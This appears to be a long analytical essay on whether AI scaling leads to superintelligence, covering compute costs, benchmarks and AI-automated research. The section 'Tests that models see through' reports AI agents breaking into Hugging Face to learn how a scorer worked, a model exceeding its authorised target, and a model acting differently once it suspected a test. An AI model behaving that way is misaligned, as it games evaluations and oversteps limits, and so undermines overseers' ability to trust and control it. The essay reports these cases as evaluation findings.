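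The experiment replaced almost all the human text in each generation, which no developer has reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In their simplest mathematical case, replacing the data adds the same amount of error in every generation, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the added error shrinks as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error from the first generation.

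Keeping the old data prevents collapse, but for a model to learn anything new from its own writing, something has to separate good output from bad. If a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts, 100 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, and a program that checks answers can find it. Training on the correct attempts then teaches the model to reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. The extra information comes from the checker and from the computation used to search for correct answers.

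However, the checker has to be very accurate. If about five in 100 attempts are correct and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of the failures, almost half of the new training data will be wrong. This is why synthetic data has worked best in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked reliably. For other subjects, Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could learn from the results of their actions, in simulations or in the real world. Epoch AI also expects training to keep growing, even though it expects human text to run out before 2030. Nobody has yet shown that feedback from the world can replace human text in fields such as law or management, where results are slow and hard to judge.

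### The cost of learning by reward

Training models by trial and error (reinforcement learning) instead of on more text takes a lot of computation. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord compared two curves that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model, on a mathematics competition. When the model used 100 times as much computation on each answer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. The curve for reinforcement learning was about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so the same gain would take roughly 10,000 times as much training computation.

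Ord combined this with earlier estimates that using 1,000 times as much computation per answer helps about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as computation per answer does, so it would have to grow a millionfold to give the same benefit.

Labs did not notice at first how much compute this takes, because they started with so little reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only 9%, from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it by 82%, to 200, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. xAI said that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining with Grok 4, which would put it at the start of the third increase. Ord's slopes come from one model and one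 kind of test, so the millionfold figure is very rough, but the arithmetic above applies to every lab.

Epoch AI's researchers reply that long reasoning won't stay expensive, because the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, and another estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. If long reasoning multiplies the computation needed for an answer by 1,000, a 13-fold yearly decline would bring the price back to its original level in under three years. Part of that decline comes from competition between sellers. DeepMind's researchers expect the underlying computing cost to fall fourfold a year, and at that rate it would take five years.

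This answers Ord's worry about a model's users better than his worry about training it. Cheaper generation makes reinforcement learning cheaper, since much of the work is generating attempts, but at the rate of fourfold a year, a millionfold increase would still take about ten years if spending stayed the same. Labs must also divide their chips between training and customers. In May 2026, demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the price of renting chips had risen by about 30% that year.

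### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over three years, effective computation would grow 27-fold at the low rate and 216,000-fold at the high rate, so the choice of estimate matters more than any forecast of chip production.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the computation needed to reach a given pretraining loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. The later estimate of sixfold uses benchmark scores, so it also counts reasoning training and other improvements that don't lower pretraining loss.

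Aaron Scher's estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), measures how quickly cheaper models match the scores of earlier frontier models. Their developers can train them on the output of larger models and concentrate on abilities that someone else has already shown to be possible. A lab trying to build the most capable model yet can do neither. The lower estimates are therefore more relevant to superintelligence, while the higher ones are a better guide to how soon an ability becomes cheap after it first appears.

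Even the lower estimates may not hold for models of every size. Some methods, including the transformer, save more computation in large models than in small ones. If a lab stopped making its models bigger, its algorithms might also improve more slowly, particularly since researchers need a lot of computation to test new ideas.

### If spending slows first

None of the physical limits rules out a training run several hundred times the size of Grok 4 by about 2030. Money is the input most likely to fall short before then, because growth at the recent rate requires AI revenue to keep multiplying each year. Investors could also lose confidence much faster than a shortage of chips or power would develop.

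Training compute could keep growing even if a company spent the same amount every year, because the company would still add chips to those it already has and could devote more of them to training. Once it had used up those options, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, which is 1.49-fold a year. A hundredfold increase would then take eleven and a half years, compared with less than three at the fivefold rate. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts a slowdown of about this size after 2027–2029, and estimates that the next stretch of scaling could then take 20 to 25 years instead of six. The rate of algorithmic progress would become much more important, because if algorithms also improved threefold a year, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would still take only about three years.

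Epoch AI says that trends in computation cannot predict when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), because nobody knows how much computation AGI requires, but they do affect which years are most likely. If scaling is enough and AGI requires no more than a few hundred times the computation of today's largest known training run, it could well arrive by about 2030. If it requires much more, it could take far longer, unless AI itself speeds up the search for better algorithms. For anyone who expects scaling to succeed, AGI is therefore more likely to arrive in the next few years than in an equally long period in the 2030s.

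## Whether measured gains amount to general capability

More computation matters to this argument only if it makes models more capable in general. The main evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to many models. Scores have risen much faster since 2025 than most sceptics expected. But a developer can raise a score by training on similar problems, so the scaling view also depends on the gains carrying over to tasks that nobody prepared the model for.

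### Puzzles that test learning

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. It gets credit only if every square is right.

On ARC-AGI-2, the harder of these two versions, leading models scored about 3% in spring 2025. By that November, the start-up Poetiq claimed to have passed the human average of 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq's software had a model write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 95.0% in September 2026, according to *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

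Mowshowitz points out that scores on a fixed test usually follow an S-shaped curve, because its questions don't differ much in difficulty. A small improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all, so a rise from 3% to 95% in 16 months doesn't mean that models became thirty times as intelligent.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level without having seen it before. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than that median.

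That is a higher standard than average human performance, because half the people who finish a level take more actions than the median, and those who give up score zero. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
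| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

### Why the harness matters

In ARC-AGI-3, the harness shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward any notes it writes, but not the private reasoning behind them.

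*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how changes to the test harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol's results. The original harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again before the next one. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises old material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

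ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same two features raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% and lowered the cost of its best run from $26,000 to $19,000. Astra scored 96.7% in this harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above its score with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two models had used different harnesses; the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

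Older models could also do much better than their official scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, although they replayed the games that went badly and kept the better score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a near-perfect score for Opus 5 with general-purpose software, but both results are self-reported.

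Better record-keeping raised the low scores of early 2026 a great deal. It would have helped very little if the main cause had been the one sceptics give, that language models can't learn from experience as they go. The models could therefore already learn within a single game. Their weights are frozen, though, so they don't start the next game as better players. The harness results weaken the claim that models can't learn a new task at all, but leave open whether they can build up skill over months.

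The results are also hard to credit to scale alone, because Astra's last 37 points came from better software around a finished model, with no extra training and less spending on each run. Whether that counts as the model's own ability depends partly on the definition. Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Fable 5.2's 79% suggests that models are getting better at this too.

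### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes during a game but not its practice in training, which should count under Chollet's own definition of intelligence. Opus 5 was the first record-holder that Anthropic developed after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games, though there is no evidence that it used the actual ones.

Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, give some reason to doubt that the gains are general. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Gary Marcus would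 predict this, but it is one tester's result for one model, and it predates Astra.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The hardest, in Tier 4, are research-level. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model answered about 5% of its problems correctly. In June 2026, Fable 5 got 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for that model.

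The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026. Tier 4 of that set has only 43 problems, so Fable 5's 13-point lead amounts to about six problems. These flaws are far too small to explain a rise from 5% to 98%, but the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

Unsolved problems are a better test, because no answer exists for a model to have memorised. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every logical step. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The manuscripts cover prominent subjects, including the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, so readers need to check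 whether each one has a Lean proof before relying on it.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the paper's claim and that the result is new and worth having. Genewein and colleagues accordingly describe other recent work with caution. They list a "proposed" Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed of quantum computers, and "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how hard certain problems are for any computer.

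Formal checking may soon be less of a bottleneck. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 working together translated the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours.

The mathematical results are good evidence that language models do more than repeat what people have written. They are weaker evidence of general ability, because in mathematics developers can train a model against an automatic checker as often as they can afford.

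### Cybersecurity

Breaking into software has the same advantage, since an attack either works or fails. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, another such test, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, according to Willison, so Astra's perfect score on the first test doesn't show that it has mastered the skill.

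Discoveries in real software are more convincing than either score. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that models found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let a user gain extra privileges, and drafted repairs for them. Nobody wrote these flaws as test questions, and professional programmers had worked on both projects for decades.

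### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task can be before a model becomes likely to fail. Its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. Training a simple image classifier takes about 45 minutes, for instance, and training one that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours. They then have the model attempt the tasks and fit a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

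p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is exactly one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the length of the task for a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. An employer who needs near-certain success can therefore rely on the model only for tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

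The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's figures from January 2026 show a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, and later estimates are around four months. The choice of tasks affects these rates. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). Those revisions alone add between one and two doublings to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

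In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so one extra success among them raises the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. If a model passed all five, METR would have almost no information about where its success rate falls to one half. METR therefore calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

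### Extending the trend to a month and a year

If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach a working month (about 160 hours) after 3.3 doublings and a working year (about 2,000 hours) after seven. The last column below assumes that k stays at 1, which puts the 80% horizon two doublings, or eight months, behind.

| Length of task for a person | 50% success | 80% success |
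|---|---|---|
| One month | April 2027 | December 2027 |
| One year | July 2028 | March 2029 |

The projected date for year-long tasks depends most on how quickly the length of tasks models can complete doubles. A model would reach year-long tasks in April 2030 if the doubling time is seven months, or in November 2027 if it is 89 days. The starting point has less effect, since METR's confidence interval moves the July 2028 date only within the range of December 2027 to November 2028.

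These dates also depend on the rate staying constant, which requires money, chips and better methods to keep coming at the same pace. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have a clear goal and a way to score the result, so the trend must also hold for work that has neither. It must also hold for year-long tasks, which may not be just longer versions of short ones. A person who spends a year on a project learns from colleagues, changes the plan and gets much better at the job. A model might be able to do each week's work separately and still fail to complete the project.

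Reliability has to improve as fast as task length grows. If a fatal, uncorrected mistake is equally likely in every hour of work, going from 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks requires such mistakes to become 125 times rarer. This is Yann LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. Developers have kept reducing the error rate so far, but that does not show they can halve it about seven more times. The table is best read as what happens if nothing changes, and the last two columns would move by years if one assumption failed.

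### The models of November 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November. Artificial Analysis, which combines a range of tests into one index, ranks them closely together.

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | Not listed | Not listed |
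| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 94.2% | 99.1% |

As of 20 November, ARC Prize doesn't list the harness used for each score, but Fable 5.2's score matches its result with Anthropic's own harness. The index scores are comparable only within one edition. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, and its much stronger successor later scored almost the same because Artificial Analysis had revised the index.

The ranking of models also depends on the subject. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 in agentic scientific research and in building interactive 3D scenes, but behind it in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. OpenAI claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covers all 122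 tasks while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model.

### Almost finished work

OSWorld tests whether a model can use an ordinary computer to complete tasks across several programs. On version 2.1, Fable 5.2 scores 89% with partial credit but fully completes only 55% of the tasks, so it must earn about three-quarters of the available credit, on average, on the tasks it doesn't finish. The best earlier Claude scores were 87% and 53%, so the gap between the two measures stayed at 34 points. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on version 2.0, which isn't directly comparable with either of Fable's scores.

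A tax return that is three-quarters correct is worth less than three-quarters as much as a fully correct one, especially if someone has to find the errors. Other strict scores are also well below 100%. OpenAI says that for 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly on all five attempts. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Fable 5.2 scores 7.2% and the earlier Astra 8.6%.

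General knowledge is uneven in a different way. When Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index in June, it had a hallucination rate of 55%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 55% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that experts in Anthropic's biology tests found Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, very good at searching the literature and analysing data. They also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of minor changes to existing work.

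Majumdar finds a similar pattern across benchmarks. When the top five models score close together in mathematics, their scores are near 100%, but when they score close together in writing, their scores are usually well below that. This may be because models are worse at writing, or because readers disagree about what is good, so nobody could get full marks.

### Tests that models see through

A model can also score well by attacking the test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test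 around a known incident.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lower its score. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark, suspected that customer complaints and supplier failures were traps, and took few financial risks. It also paid 40% more for its stock and had trouble remembering things, according to Andon Labs, which runs the test. The result reflects both poor business skills and the model's correct guess that it was being tested, so it is hard to say how the model would run a real shop.

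Some benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark is meant to test judgement about AI safety research, but with one shortcut removed, newer models score lower than older ones, in some cases below chance. Mowshowitz suggests that the answer key may reflect one school of thought about research.

### Which sceptical predictions survive

Critics of scaling, among others, wrongly expected language models to remain bad at unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize itself had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could solve the games. But with OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

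LeCun's claim that such models lack world models is also harder to defend in its strong form. As it played, Astra built a representation of the game and planned with it, writing compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. The games are much simpler than the physical world, since they are deterministic and reach the model as text. But Fable 5.2 also scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically for robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If outside testers confirm these results, they will be some of the best evidence so far that general training carries over to very different tasks.

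Ilya Sutskever's complaint that models do better on tests than their usefulness would suggest still applies. Reliability over long tasks also remains a concern, though developers keep increasing the task length at which it becomes a problem. Witness gives some support to Marcus's view that models struggle with unfamiliar combinations, but that evidence deserves little weight until later models have taken the same test.

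The benchmarks cannot show whether scale or new ideas produced the gains, because the labs changed model size, training methods and harnesses at the same time. They also provide very little evidence about whether a system can learn a job over months, which several sceptics consider the most important ability. Testing this would require keeping one system in the same job for months and comparing its mistakes in the first and last weeks.

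## Whether AI research done by AI will compound

Anyone who extends a trend in computation or task length to 2028 assumes that AI research will keep its present pace. If AI systems take over the research and keep getting better at it, the pace could rise, and superintelligence could arrive much sooner than one would expect from the trends.

### From Good's machine to current models

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for compounding in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

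A better machine is a better designer, but the next improvement may be harder to find. His conclusion therefore needs another premise, that designers improve faster than the problems get harder. Otherwise progress won't speed up. Most of the argument since 1965 has been about whether they would improve that fast.

The process can start before anyone builds an ultraintelligent machine. Genewein and colleagues think a weak form of it is plausibly happening already, because reasoning models can produce better training data for their successors. Current models also write much of the code that labs use to train new ones.

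### A simple model of the loop

Suppose AI does all of a lab's research on a fixed stock of chips. If the lab doubles the efficiency of its software, it can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so research goes twice as fast. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The lab does that research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

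If r is 1.25, the second doubling needs about 1.74 times as much research as the first and takes 0.87 times as long. If r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much and takes 1.19 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0 | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
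| 1.25 | 12, 10.4, 9.1 | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0 | 3.3 years |

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. At r = 1.25, the doubling times add up to less than eight years however many doublings there are, so the formula gives infinite efficiency within that time, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before then, but they say nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

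The starting pace matters as much as r. If full automation immediately made research eight times as fast, the first doubling would take six weeks and every time in the table would shrink by the same factor. Even at r = 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last, a lab would get its thousandfold gain in about three years, which is extremely fast by present standards.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take nearly three years at the bottom of that range and about seven months at the top. The paper gives about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten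 years into one.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that AI already does all the research, but labs are automating research piece by piece. If AI made 80% of the work instantaneous and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, research could go no more than five times as fast. The remaining human work would limit progress until AI could do that too.

Training also takes time. A lab that discovers a better training method has to train a new model before it gets a better AI researcher, and a large run can last months. Some improvements, such as running an existing model more cheaply, take effect sooner. The model behind the table also counts better software only as a way to run more copies. A more capable AI might have ideas that no number of weaker ones would have, which would make the loop faster than the table suggests.

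A constant r is also unrealistic, because r must fall as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do. The chips would not stay fixed either, since AI could help design better ones or earn the money to buy more, though both depend on factories that take years to build.

The most disputed omission is computing power for experiments. AI researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they train a model with it. If a lab has enough chips for ten large experiments a week, it can run only ten, whether it employs a hundred researchers or a million.

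### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe this question with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing chips. If it is below 1, each input limits what the other can achieve. Suppose research labour L and experimental computation K start with equal importance and the pace of research is

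Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ equals 1 − 1/σ and σ is the elasticity. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L times K.) If K stays at 1 while AI multiplies the labour, the pace rises as follows.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the pace of research, and the feedback loop would stall unless the lab kept adding chips.

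In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They first counted all the computation available for research and got an elasticity well above 1. Then, for the same labs and years, they counted how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of the best models of the time, and got an elasticity near zero. If a lab's chips multiplied a hundredfold and its models also grew a hundredfold, it would have far more computation by the first measure but could run only as many experiments as before by the second.

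The dispute is therefore partly about whether small experiments are good enough. Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought think that AI researchers could learn more from smaller experiments, choose experiments better and stop failing ones early. If experiments at a hundredth of the full size gave reliable answers, the same chips could run a hundred times as many. But some of the most valuable methods help large models most, so a small test can understate the value of a good idea or miss it.

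Better judgement about which ideas to test would help even if every experiment had to be large. If a lab tests ten ideas a week and 5% of them work, it makes one advance every two weeks. If its researchers could pick ideas that work 20% of the time, it would make two advances a week with the same chips. For AI to make up for limited computation in this way, it would have to be good at choosing ideas, and the labs' own staff say it is still weak at this.

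The historical data can't settle whether AI research done by AI will compound, because no lab has ever had its research labour multiply a thousandfold while its chips stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates come from years when computation grew much faster than staff, so it would be risky to rely on either if research labour grew much faster than computation.

### Whether the improvements run out

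The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), doubts that growth could keep accelerating through enough generations to produce the explosion Good described, partly because good ideas get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the usual doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

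In the model, falling productivity per researcher isn't enough to rule out an explosion. Chip density doubled about 21 times over those four decades, while research effort doubled a little over four times. This implies an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1, so the returns would have been high enough for an explosion if better chips had automatically supplied more researchers. They didn't, and chip-makers also spent heavily on equipment, so the figure is weak evidence about r for AI software.

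Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer. An r above 1 today could fall below 1 after a few doublings, once a lab has used up the easy improvements. How much this matters depends on how many doublings superintelligence requires. The developer in an earlier example could run 20 expert-level copies and needed 200,000 to reach DeepMind's bar for superintelligence, which would take about 13 doublings of efficiency on the same chips. If r stayed above 1 for only three doublings, the developer would have 160 copies by then.

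### What Anthropic's code and ratings measure

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

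A later measure covers research more directly. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. But the company used its own models to produce these ratings, which may misidentify who did the important part of a project. If the 26% that Claude leads required no human time and everything else went on as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

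In September, Anthropic still said it saw no sustained twofold acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and later at about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5.

### METR's investigation

The best outside evidence appeared on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, METR's access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on agents and about 15 interviews with key staff.

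METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

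METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders had suspected that it did. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* argued in May that Claude Mythos's unusual jump might have come from an increase in computation that Anthropic could not sustain. METR roughly guesses that AI's own contribution accounts for 80% of the speed-up. If so, without that contribution Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is very uncertain about that share, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

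The finding surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

There are several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic may have improved less at messier work. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani also report some disagreement within METR's team. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying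 that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

Anthropic's own account of automated research has not always been reliable. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. After reviewing the August report, METR said the public version understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

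### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff had reported half that a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, and people are known to misjudge how much AI tools speed them up. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

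Even if the staff's answers are accurate, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole job goes 1.85 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. If AI made them only 6 times as fast at that half, the whole job would go 1.71 times as fast. The staff's reported productivity could therefore double again with little effect on the pace of research. Further acceleration would have to come from the half that AI hasn't yet sped up.

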